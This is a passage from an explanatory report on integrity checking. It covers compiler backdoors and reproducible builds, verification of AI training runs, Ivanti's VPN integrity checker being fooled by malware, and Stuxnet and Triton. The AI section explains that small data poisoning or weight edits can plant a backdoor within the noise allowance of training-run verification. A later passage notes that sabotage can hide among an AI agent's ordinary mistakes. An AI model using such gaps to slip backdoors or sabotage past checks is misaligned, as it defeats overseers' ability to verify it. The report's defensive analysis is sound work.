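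The GCC test also didn't clear a compiler that people were using. Wheeler wanted to check the copy shipped with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built that copy. So he had to build a fresh copy of GCC, and he chose an old version because Intel's compiler rejected the newer ones he tried. The test shows that the method works on a large compiler, which was its purpose.

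A match also doesn't show whether the source itself is clean. Wheeler warns that an attacker could put the backdoor into the source of one version and remove it from the next. The next version's executable can still contain the backdoor, and a reviewer who reads only the latest source won't find it. Running the test on every release, with an outside compiler each time, prevents this.

Thompson noted that he could also have put the backdoor in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels. Wheeler proposes treating those programs as part of the compiler and rebuilding them in the same way, provided their source is available. Chips are harder to check because the investigator has no simple way to establish that two are identical.

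### Reproducible builds and small starting programs

Fedora's missing records illustrate a wider problem. An outsider can check a published program against its source only if compiling that source again gives the same file. Small details, such as the compilation time or the folder name, often prevent this. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same bytes.

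Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on making its builds reproducible since at least 2013. Test results from Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the practice, list 36,285 of 37,679 source packages (96.3%) for Debian's next release as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 2.0% gave differing results, and most of the rest failed to build.

In May 2026, Debian made this goal a rule. Reproducible Builds quotes Debian's release team as saying that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reports that since 9 May, Debian's software has blocked packages that fail the check from entering the branch that will become Debian 14.

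Test builds show that a package can be reproducible, but a user needs to know whether the file on the download server matches its source. To address this, reproduce.debian.net monitors the official package collections and tries to rebuild what it finds there (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Levsen (2026) presented this work in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* at a Debian conference on the day the new rule took effect. Work on individual packages also continued in June, when Lamb (2026) submitted patches for more than a dozen and reported another whose files changed depending on a build option.

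Reproducible builds are good at exposing tampering with a single build server, because other people's rebuilds will not match that server's files. They would not expose Thompson's backdoor. Everyone must use the same version of the compiler to get the same bytes, and if its executable is backdoored, every rebuild will contain the same backdoor and every hash will agree. More people rebuilding the package would not fix this common-mode failure. Reproducibility does make the exact comparison in diverse double-compiling much easier.

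Another approach is to avoid relying on a compiler that has compiled itself. Cox explains that the developers of the Go programming language build each version of its compiler with an earlier one. Anyone can repeat the chain from version 1.4, which was written in C. Cox concludes that Go's own compiler therefore cannot contain a backdoor that is absent from its source code, but the chain still starts with a C compiler that somebody has to trust or check.

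To bootstrap a compiler, someone writes a program small enough to inspect byte by byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continues until the tools can build a full compiler. *debian reproducible builds mandate*, an unsigned blog post, says that the Linux system Guix aims for a starting program that people can audit by hand. This would replace trust in a large executable with trust in the people who inspected a small one, who would still have to trust the processor that runs it.

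### Checking a training run from its records

Training an AI model resembles compiling. The training data and code correspond to the source, and the weights correspond to the executable. If a developer has kept the data, code and checkpoints, an investigator could in principle repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

Even an honest repeat of the training run will not produce identical weights. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Training chips do many sums in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The differences then affect later steps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore rejects an exact comparison of complete runs. Repeating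 the whole run would also take as much computation as the original training.

They propose checking parts of the run instead. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and the series of checkpoints. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next reported checkpoint:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance each has moved from the starting checkpoint

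If two results have each moved 100 units and end up 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts errors below a limit based on the normal variation between honest runs. A stricter limit causes more false alarms but lets less tampering through.

Even this takes too much computation to do for every segment, so Choi and colleagues add a lighter test based on memorisation. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier can sample the data for each segment and check that the model's advantage on it peaks at the right checkpoint. If the developer invented the checkpoint or trained on something else, the peak will be missing.

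A dishonest developer might also search for a different dataset that would lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes both, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the checkpoints. When run on 1% of the data, the memorisation and ordering tests together add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, and retraining segments adds more.

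The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and simulated several ways of cheating. When the researchers joined the records of two different training runs, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no memory of the earlier data. When they invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump, the memorisation test detected the fakes.

Secretly added data was harder to catch because the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it has never seen. Adding 5% of material from a different source to one segment still moved the weights further than usual, and retraining that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

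An attacker can insert a backdoor with much less data than that. Each segment in the experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents that Banerjee and Aarne describe total about 287,000 tokens, or less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect additions this small, or small direct changes to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. Comparing compilers is powerful because a single wrong bit counts as a failure, whereas a verifier of training has to allow for noise, and an attacker can hide a backdoor within that allowance.

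To run the tests, the verifier needs access to confidential data and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the protection against substituted data requires the developer to know all the data in advance. Choi and colleagues offered the method as an opening proposal and did not claim that it was secure against every attack.

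After an incident, the tests could still help establish whether an intruder had replaced checkpoints or run a substantial amount of undisclosed training. They would not find poison in the data that the developer had recorded, because a model faithfully retrained on the same documents would probably learn the same backdoor. Even a perfect match would show only that these data produced these weights, just as a matching compiler shows only that the executable came from its source. Unlike the compiler's source, which a programmer can read, the training data runs to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read.

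## The Ivanti integrity checker that passed compromised devices

Checking a compiler with a second compiler works because an attacker is unlikely to have compromised both. The software company Ivanti's integrity check for its Connect Secure appliances lacked this separation. These appliances are physical or virtual machines that let staff log in to their organisation's internal network remotely through a VPN, an encrypted connection. Attackers have repeatedly targeted them because they are exposed to the internet and handle the passwords of everyone who logs in.

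Customers can't easily inspect an appliance to see whether an attack has succeeded, because Ivanti manages the software and encrypts part of the disk. The obvious way to check is to run Ivanti's own Integrity Checker Tool.

### How the checker works

The integrity checker has a list of the files that should be on the appliance, with a hash for each. It recalculates the hashes and reports any file that has changed or isn't on the list. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal version, which comes with the appliance's software and runs periodic scans. Customers can also download an external version, which an intruder can't edit before the download. But this version also runs on the suspect appliance, which has to load it and supply the files it checks.

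The tool worked well at first. *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that several organisations confirmed intrusions by running it after its release on 31 March 2021. CISA called the tool accurate but warned that it checked only the software version then running. An upgrade leaves the old version on the disk as a fallback until the next upgrade overwrites it. A customer who upgraded before running the tool could therefore get a clean result while traces of the intruder remained in the old version.

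### The attacks of early 2024

The security company Volexity discovered the next major campaign in December 2023 through its monitoring of a customer's network, not through the checker. It noticed someone moving suspiciously from machine to machine. On 10 January 2024 it reported that attackers were combining two flaws in the appliances to run commands without logging in. Ivanti issued temporary protections, attackers bypassed them, and Ivanti then disclosed three more flaws.

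CISA ordered US federal agencies to disconnect their appliances as the first step of an emergency directive. Ivanti complains that the media reported only this step, and says that CISA revised the directive on 9 February to clarify that agencies could switch the appliances back on after patching them.

On 29 February, CISA published *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The advisory reports that the checker had failed to detect compromise in several incidents CISA investigated. The checker had reported no mismatched files on appliances where CISA found web shells, which are small hidden programs that run commands an attacker sends over the web. Attackers had also overwritten files, falsified timestamps and returned appliances to a "clean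 state".

The tool has failed if it misses a web shell. But when an attacker has cleaned up, a result showing that the files are now in order may be correct, and the customer is the one who errs by concluding that nobody broke in. The attacker may still have everyone's passwords even after leaving nothing on the appliance.

An attacker could also evade the checker without manipulating its scan, by placing a backdoor in a directory it did not check. The security company Eclypsium found that the tool skipped a dozen directories, according to Vulners, a security database that carries news reports.

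CISA then tested how far an attacker could get. Its researchers downloaded a free virtual appliance, put it on a closed network and broke in through the flaws real attackers had used. They recovered an administrator's password for the whole network in plain text. They also kept full control of the appliance after factory resets and upgrades, while the integrity checks reported a clean installation. To find their means of keeping access, a customer would have had to decrypt the encrypted part of the disk and compare it with a clean installation, which CISA considered impractical for most administrators.

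The advisory told organisations to assume that a skilled attacker might stay hidden on an appliance after a reset, and to weigh that risk when deciding whether to keep using the product. It also told them to run the newest external version of the checker. The two recommendations are consistent because an alarm is useful even if a clean result proves little.

### Ivanti's reply

Ivanti disputed that the laboratory result applied to its customers. It argued that anyone trying the technique remotely on a live appliance would lose the connection and so wouldn't gain lasting access. Neither Ivanti, CISA nor the Google-owned security company Mandiant had seen the technique in a real attack. Ivanti also knew of no intruder who had kept access after a customer installed the updates and reset the appliance. It said that customers who had patched and successfully reset a physical appliance, or installed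 a new copy of a virtual one, were not at risk from the technique.

Ivanti also defended the checker, pointing out that CISA and Mandiant both recommended the updated external version, which it had released on 27 February. It said that the tool focuses on known attack methods to keep false alarms low, and that customers should combine it with continuous monitoring. It added that the tool takes a snapshot and can't necessarily detect an intruder who has already removed the traces of the intrusion.

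Some outside evidence supports this reply. Google Cloud published Mandiant's finding that attackers tried to make their malware survive factory resets but failed because they had not allowed for an encryption key mismatch. The advisory's summary also says that the internal checker and the previous external one were the versions that failed in real incidents, so those failures don't show that the new version was defective.

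Ivanti's other arguments are weaker. The fact that Ivanti knew of no surviving intruder is weak evidence, because the standard way to look for one is a tool that CISA's researchers had just fooled. The attackers Mandiant observed failed because of a programming mistake, which they or others could correct. Ivanti also didn't say whether anyone had tried CISA's technique on a live appliance or whether its view was based only on analysis.

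CISA and Ivanti disagreed less than the exchange suggests, since neither was recommending that customers rely on the kind of factory reset that CISA had defeated. CISA had tested a virtual appliance, and Ivanti had acknowledged two days before the advisory that factory resets of virtual appliances had not been "consistently successful". It told customers who still needed to clean a virtual appliance to install a new copy instead. The two still disagreed about whether an attacker could use the technique over the internet, which a test on a closed network can't settle.

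### Malware that rewrote the reference list

Attackers exploited another flaw in the appliances from mid-December 2024, and Ivanti disclosed it on 8 January 2025. Wolfram and colleagues, who investigated for Mandiant, found malware that changed files on the appliance and then replaced their hashes in the checker's list so that the altered files matched. Some of the malware also signed the altered list with a new key. A signature protects a list only if the verifier already has the right public key from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

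The malware also blocked upgrades. An administrator who started one saw a convincing progress display run to the end, and the appliance then showed the new version number while still running the old software. This is more harmful than an error message, because an administrator who believes the upgrade worked will probably stop investigating.

CISA analysed related malware, which it named RESURGE, from an appliance at a critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* reports that RESURGE could alter the checking code to stop it recording mismatches. AHA's *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks* explains that CISA added in February 2026 that the malware can lie dormant until its operator connects, which helps it escape routine scans.

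The checker still helped expose this campaign. Wolfram and colleagues write that Ivanti and its customers identified the compromise from the checker's results and other security monitoring. They also show that a scan of a compromised appliance completed fewer steps than a scan of a healthy one, so an administrator who knew the usual number could have noticed. The attackers deleted log entries about failures of the internal checker, presumably because it had sometimes detected them.

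Each part of the check was somewhere the attackers could change it:

| Part of the check | What attackers did | Where it would be safer |
|---|---|---|
| List of expected hashes | Replaced hashes to match altered files | On another machine, with the key that verifies it |
| Checking code | Stopped it recording mismatches | On another machine that reads a copy of the disk |
| Upgrade display and version number | Showed an upgrade that had not happened | Read from a copy of the disk |
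| Logs | Deleted entries and blocked their transmission | On a separate log server |

NIST's advice to send logs continuously to a separate server would have helped only partly, because soon after breaking in, the attackers stopped the appliance from sending them. But if a busy gateway suddenly stops sending logs, that is a reason to investigate.

Someone with full control of the appliance can change a better checker as easily as the original, so Ivanti could not have fixed this by adding more files to the list or scanning more often. In its 2024 advisory, CISA recommended that organisations choosing a VPN look for products they can restore from trusted media. It warned that if a device's software can modify the tools that validate it, the only way to establish a root of trust is to return the device to the manufacturer. Another approach is to store the measurements on a separate chip.

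### An attack that left the files alone

In October 2026, Volexity found an attack that didn't need to tamper with the checker. The attacker combined three zero-days, flaws exploited before the vendor has a fix, to take full control of an up-to-date Connect Secure appliance. Cybernews' *Hackers chain three Ivanti zero-days* (2026) quotes Volexity as saying that the attacker installed no malware or web shell and instead broke in again for every command. Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root on fully patched VPN* (2026) adds that the attacker changed program code only in the appliance's memory, restored the configuration data afterwards and edited the logs.

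The checker compares files on the disk, and these were unchanged, so it reported nothing even though the attacker had collected passwords and searched the internal network. Moving the checker to another machine would not have helped, because a disk image would have contained the same unchanged files. An AI server that hashes the weights on its disk has a similar gap, because the model runs from a copy in memory.

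Volexity found the attack by examining the appliance's memory. iTnews' *Attackers chain three Ivanti VPN zero-days for root access* notes that Volexity sells the software it used and had confirmed only one victim. It therefore has a commercial reason to stress memory analysis, and one case doesn't show how common such attacks are. But CISA, which doesn't sell such software, also ordered federal agencies to examine their appliances for signs of compromise. In SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*, a director at the security company Arctic Wolf says CISA considers network and memory forensics necessary to confirm a compromise.

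By early November Ivanti had fixed all three flaws. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) quotes the security company Rapid7, which advises customers to still look for signs of compromise after patching, because a clean result from the checker doesn't rule out a compromise. Patching blocks further attacks through the flaws but doesn't remove an intruder or recover stolen passwords.

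### Examining the appliance from outside

An investigator who doesn't trust the appliance's software can copy the disk and read the copy on another machine. This is easiest with a virtual appliance, because the host computer can copy its disk while the appliance is switched off. The investigator then calculates the hash of every file and compares it with the hash of the same file in a fresh installation of the same version. The appliance's programs don't run during this check, so they can't hide a file or change a result. The investigator still has to trust the host computer, the examining machine and Ivanti's original software.

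Encryption hinders investigators, who see only scrambled data without the key. Ivanti's February 2024 update made investigation a little easier by giving customers an unencrypted snapshot of the appliance's files when the external checker finds new or changed ones. Before that, customers needed Ivanti's support staff to decrypt the snapshots. But the appliance still produces the snapshot, so malware could in principle leave its own files out.

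Cross-view comparison looks for this kind of omission. The investigator lists the files through the running appliance, then makes a second list from the disk image on another machine. If a file appears only in the second list, something on the appliance may be hiding it. Files legitimately created or deleted between the two listings also cause differences, so the investigator should make the lists as close together in time as possible.

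The method doesn't need a list of known-good hashes, so it is useful for products whose maker doesn't publish one. However, it detects only concealment, so it misses malware that appears in both lists. The investigator should therefore also compare the disk image with a clean installation, which can reveal files the intruder didn't hide.

An investigator can also compare the program code running in an appliance's memory, using a captured copy, with the code Ivanti supplied on the disk. An unexplained difference could reveal a change like the one in the October attack, if the investigator captures the memory before the change disappears. Virtual appliances again have an advantage, because the host can record their memory without using their software.

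Restarting an appliance erases its memory, including any evidence there, so Rapid7 advises customers to save memory and logs before restarting or resetting it where possible. Restarting can also clear malicious code from memory. The security company Defused Cyber recommended it for that reason after attacks in early 2026 on Endpoint Manager Mobile, an Ivanti product for managing staff phones, as Help Net Security's *Ivanti EPMM exploitation* (2026) reports. An organisation can preserve the evidence and still clear the code if it captures the memory first. CISA's 2024 advisory lists reinstalling the software second and collecting evidence such as running processes fifth, so anyone who follows the steps in order may erase the evidence before collecting it.

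### Rebuilding from known-good media

An outside examination can miss things, and an organisation may lack the skills or time for one, but rebuilding the appliance doesn't depend on finding the intruder. For Endpoint Manager Mobile, the Dutch National Cyber Security Center helped Ivanti write a script to detect intrusions, but still told every organisation using the product to assume it had been compromised and to investigate.

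A factory reset normally relies on a copy of the software stored on the device and on the device's own programs to install it. If an intruder has changed either, the device may still be compromised after the reset. CISA (2025) recommends a factory reset for the highest level of confidence, but says that for cloud and virtual systems, the clean software must come from outside the device. For a physical appliance whose reset can't be trusted, returning it to the manufacturer may be the only option.

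The organisation's settings are harder to replace because no vendor has a clean copy of them. In 2021 CISA told customers to save the appliance's configuration, reset the appliance, install the newest software and reload the saved configuration. This could restore any administrator account the intruder had added. It is safer to use a backup from before the attack or to review every setting.

The Hacker News' *Two Ivanti EPMM Zero-Day RCE Flaws Actively Exploited, Security Updates Released* (2026) reports similar advice from Ivanti for Endpoint Manager Mobile. Ivanti told customers who found signs of compromise to restore a known-good backup, or to build a replacement and move the data across. The backup has to predate the break-in, just as a checkpoint used to recover a poisoned AI model has to predate the poisoning. The company also told customers to look for new administrators, altered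 login settings and unfamiliar apps that the system was sending to staff phones.

### Replacing every credential

Even a perfectly rebuilt appliance will let in anyone who has a valid password. CISA warned in 2021 that a factory reset removes the malicious code but may leave the intruder with access unless the organisation also changes all the passwords that passed through the appliance.

"All" includes user accounts and the other credentials stored on the appliance: passwords it uses to connect to other systems, certificates that prove its identity, keys for automated access, and session cookies that keep users logged in without a password. An intruder can use any of these from another machine, and the logins may look normal.

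Many organisations manage their accounts with Microsoft's Active Directory, which issues digital tickets that prove who a user is. A built-in account called krbtgt encrypts and signs these tickets, so an intruder with its password can forge one for any user. CISA (2025) advises resetting this password twice, because Active Directory also stores the previous one. The first reset must reach all the organisation's directory servers before the second is made.

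The organisation should rebuild the appliance before changing passwords. Some of the malware that Wolfram and colleagues found recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in, so staff who changed their passwords and then logged in before the rebuild would have given the attacker the new ones. Ivanti recommends the same order for Endpoint Manager Mobile. If the organisation can't rebuild at once, it can disconnect the appliance and change the passwords from a machine that the attacker hasn't reached.

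## Stuxnet, Triton and separate safety systems in industrial plants

Ivanti's checker ran on the appliance it checked. Designers of refineries and chemical plants try to avoid that arrangement where lives depend on the check. One set of controllers runs the process, and a separate safety system shuts it down when a reading leaves its safe limits. Engineers designed this separation to protect against accidents, but two attacks have tested it against deliberate tampering. Stuxnet, malware built to sabotage uranium centrifuges in Iran, falsified the readings that operators and alarms relied on. Triton, which investigators found at a Saudi refinery in 2017, attacked the safety controllers.

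### Control and protection

An industrial controller is a computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. It has no screen or keyboard, so operators monitor the process on other computers, which display the data it sends.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes production systems, which keep a plant running, from protection systems, which detect abnormal conditions and stop them from wrecking equipment or hurting people. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers work independently of the normal ones. They usually connect to the machinery so that once they act, the normal controllers can't keep the process going. They also act without waiting for a person to agree. E&E News, an energy news service, compares them to a household circuit breaker.

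Manufacturers must build these controllers to IEC 61508, an international standard that grades safety functions by how dependable they have to be. According to Dragos, this involves features such as error-correcting memory, duplicate components, and a design that stops the plant rather than running it with a fault. If the main processors fail completely, the part of the controller that operates the valves can still move them to a safe position.

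The Triconex controllers at the Saudi refinery each had three processors running the same program. The processors voted on every cycle, and if one disagreed with the other two, the controller took it out of service. This design protects a plant when a stray electrical fault changes a bit in one processor's memory. It doesn't protect against an error in the program itself, because all three processors make the same error and the vote is unanimous.

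### Stuxnet and the false readings

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The centrifuges broke often, so the plant had an unusual protection system that let enrichment continue when some failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours. If the gas pressure then rose too high, another valve released some of the gas.

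The earlier of Stuxnet's two attacks infected the controllers of this protection system. According to Langner, the malicious code sat between the sensors and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the program in a loop while closing valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The legitimate program kept running on the false data, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* confirms the valve attack and the replay. Symantec had at first seen only a later version of Stuxnet, in which this attack was disabled.

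This is the second failure described in the first section, an accurate report of altered data. An investigator could have examined the control room computers and found nothing wrong.

The later attack changed the speed of the centrifuges. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec's main analysis, the malware first checked that the motors were running in their usual range, between 807 and 1,210 Hz, and then set them to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it set them to 2 Hz and then back to 1,064 Hz, over 50 minutes in all. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculate that at 1,410 Hz the rotor wall would move at 443 metres per second, about as fast as its aluminium can stand. They add that a rotor may not have reached that speed before the 15 minutes were up.

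Analysts disagree about how Stuxnet hid the changes in speed. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* describes another replay, in which the malware fed recorded frequencies to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his analysis, the malicious code suspended the legitimate program, so the controller's memory kept the last speeds from before the attack. A healthy centrifuge runs at constant speed, so a frozen reading looks normal. In both accounts, the operator sees a normal speed because the reading passes through something Stuxnet controlled.

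Stuxnet also falsified what an engineer saw when inspecting a controller's program. The engineer's software, running on an infected computer, showed clean copies of the sections that Stuxnet had altered and left out the ones it had added. If the engineer loaded a corrected program, Stuxnet infected it on the way to the controller. An engineer could have avoided both problems by using a clean computer, much as investigators of an ordinary computer break-in bring their own programs.

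### What outsiders know about Natanz

Analysts inferred from Stuxnet's code that operators saw normal readings while their centrifuges broke apart. The analysts had no access to the control room, but accounts of Stuxnet often state this inference as fact.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Stuxnet's code could close valves and change motor speeds | Documented in the code |
| The code hid this from monitoring software | Documented in the code, with a dispute about the method in the speed attack |
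| Operators at Natanz saw normal readings | Inferred from the code |
| Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 | Based on inspectors' records |
| Stuxnet broke those centrifuges | Plausible but unproven |

Langner could not find the Siemens monitoring software that Stuxnet targets in any footage of the Natanz control rooms, though it may have run elsewhere in the plant. He also says there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Albright and colleagues report that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited regularly, didn't know which motor drives the plant used. Iran's president said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

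### Evidence that did not pass through the controllers

Natanz had far more sensors than the European plants on which Iran based its design, but the extra sensors would not have exposed the attack if they all reported through infected controllers. Langner thinks Stuxnet probably also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, which would have made even the displays on the pressure control units wrong. A mechanical gauge on the pipe would have shown the real pressure. To detect the speed attack, a technician could have put a frequency meter with its own display on a motor's supply cable.

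People might also have heard the speed attack. Langner argues that experienced staff who took off their ear protection could have noticed a group of 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and starting again. Albright and colleagues think the motors may have slowed less than that, by under 200 Hz, before the attack ended. If the pitch of the noise follows the speed of the rotors, a drop of 200 Hz would lower it by three or four semitones, which most people can hear.

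The IAEA collected the only known outside physical evidence. Its inspectors counted centrifuges, and in February 2010 they reported that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) describes how the agency's surveillance cameras recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. Stuxnet's false readings could not affect the inspectors' counts or the camera footage.

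This evidence shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary breakage at up to 10% a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. Iran therefore replaced more centrifuges in a few months than would ordinarily break in a year. A bad batch of centrifuges could explain that too, although Albright and colleagues find it odd that a bad batch would run so long before failing. The plant's output of enriched uranium even rose during the same period.

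Langner believes that the attackers kept the damage low so that it would look like the unreliability Iran's engineers were used to. A system that often fails for innocent reasons is easier to sabotage unnoticed, because each new failure is weak evidence of tampering. The same would apply to an AI agent that regularly makes careless mistakes.

It is less clear how well separate protection would have worked against the speed attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* explains that Stuxnet switched off the warnings and safety controls in the system that drove the motors, but that other safety systems might still have intervened. Langner found no attempt in the speed attack to disable the plant's main protection system, and expects that this system would have isolated any centrifuge that broke. That would have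 limited the damage without revealing the cause to the engineers.

### Triton and the safety controllers

Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, used Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, finds that by May 2017 intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator passwords to move into the plant's control network, and from there to the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

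In June, a safety controller stopped part of the plant although everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and took it to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the whole refinery stopped, that the specialists blamed a mechanical failure, and that the plant restarted after a week.

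At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, safety controllers shut the plant down again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. This time the owner ordered a wider investigation. FireEye, a security company that worked on the case, found that the program code in the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check, so the controllers went into their safe state (quoted in CircleID, *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure*, 2017).

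FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*.

The redundant processors therefore exposed the attack only because the intruders had made a mistake. If they had loaded identical code into every processor, comparing them would presumably have shown no difference. As in the Ivanti case, later attackers could correct the mistake. Comparing the program with an approved copy stored elsewhere would detect a change even if all the processors ran the same code.

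### Why nobody found the intruders in June

In June the specialists tested a controller to find out whether it was faulty, but much of the evidence of an intrusion was elsewhere. After the August shutdown, engineers looked at the networks and found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which should have been isolated from each other. A team from Saudi Aramco, the oil company that partly owns Petro Rabigh, then discovered the Triton files and a lot of other malware.

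The specialists may have lost some evidence when they took the controller away. E&E News reports that parts of Triton embedded themselves in the controller's memory, and unplugging a controller can erase its memory, as restarting an Ivanti appliance does. Whether any evidence was lost this way in June is a guess.

The specialists' conclusion was more reasonable than it looks now. Hardware faults do trip safety controllers, and that December Dragos still described safety systems as equipment that attackers had not previously targeted. If sabotage seems very unlikely, an unexplained shutdown will not make it seem likely. But the specialists found no mechanical fault that explained the shutdown. They found nothing unusual, which is equally compatible with a brief fault that had cleared and with tampering that their tests could not detect. Comparing the controller's program with an approved copy,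 on a computer that had never been connected to the plant, might have helped to show which had happened.

Schneider was also examining its own product, which may have mattered. A manufacturer's specialists know how their hardware breaks and will look for that first, though nothing suggests that Schneider's staff held anything back. E&E News writes that analysts consider the June visit a missed opportunity. The intruders gained two more months, and according to Idaho National Laboratory, they tested their programs several times in that period.

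The later investigation found that the intruders had compromised at least six safety controllers. Dragos had written in December 2017 that Triton used no inherent flaw in Schneider's product, but it had not received all of the malware's files. Schneider's investigators, who had more evidence, later reported that the intruders had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller.

The intruders were still inside Petro Rabigh's office network after the malware was found. Once they realised that the company had noticed them, they deleted Triton from the engineering computers. Petro Rabigh changed its passwords and began to require a second login code sent by text message, but the intruders replaced phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes. Intruders can capture new credentials if a company issues them before rebuilding the systems that handle them. Aramco's team could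 not get the intruders out, and Petro Rabigh hired FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant to do it.

### A shared network and a key in the wrong position

The safety controllers were separate machines with their own programs, but the intruders could reach them from the control network. Dragos explains that many plants connect the two systems because doing so reduces wiring and support staff, lets operators see both on one screen, and lets each system use the other's sensors. However, the connection also lets anyone who takes over a computer on the control network attack the safety controllers directly. Remote access increases the risk, because someone who steals an engineer's password may not need to go near the plant.

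Plants can keep some of the benefits with less of the risk:

| Connection between control and safety systems | What the plant gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Cheap wiring, shared data and screens | An intruder on the control network can reach the safety controllers |
| Firewall that only lets data be read | Operators still see safety data | Engineers must go to the safety workstation to change a program, and the firewall may have flaws |
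| Completely separate networks | Most protection from intruders | Safety sensors can't help with ordinary control |

Engineers change safety programs much less often than ordinary control programs, so having to walk to a workstation is less of an inconvenience. The read-only firewall works only if the plant also puts the safety workstation behind it. If the workstation stays on the control network, an intruder can use it to send changes that look legitimate.

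Each Triconex controller also had a physical key switch. The controller's program can be changed when the switch is in the "program" position but not when it is in the "run" position. Someone had left the switch in the program position while the plant was operating. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in that position, so turning the key to "run" would have protected each of those controllers from this attack.

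A key switch is useful because a remote intruder can't turn it. But people have to turn it back after every change, and leaving it in the program position has no visible effect until someone exploits it. A plant could set off an alarm whenever a controller stays in program mode for more than a few hours. Operators still need to check the controller after a break-in, because turning the key may prevent further changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the controller's own software reads the switch's position, altered software could also ignore it.

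### When two safeguards fail together

The shared network exposed Petro Rabigh to a common-mode failure. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much such failures matter even without an attacker.

Suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, and each fails on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it ought to act, which engineers call demands. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail together on one demand in a million, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a wrong setting that a technician has copied into each. These shared failures happen at a rate of:

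5% × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The two channels will also occasionally fail together by coincidence, but this adds less than one in a million to the probability of failure per demand. The pair therefore fails about once in 20,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as if the two channels' failure probabilities were simply multiplied.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail together |
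|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third channel with the same weakness would leave the chance that all channels fail at about one in 20,000, because the wrong setting would disable all three. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, to 2.5%, would lower that chance to about one in 39,000. Once a plant has two decent channels, making them more different from each other usually achieves more than spending the same money on another copy.

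An attacker can make the figures much worse. If one stolen password opens both channels, an intruder who disables one can disable the other too, so the plant may be close to the bottom row of the table for this kind of failure. If the ordinary control system lets a dangerous condition develop once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one demand in 1,000, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years, but only if the two failures are unrelated. An intruder who controls both systems can switch off the protection and create the dangerous condition at the same time. At Petro Rabigh, investigators took access to the safety controllers as a sign that the intruders had also breached the control system.

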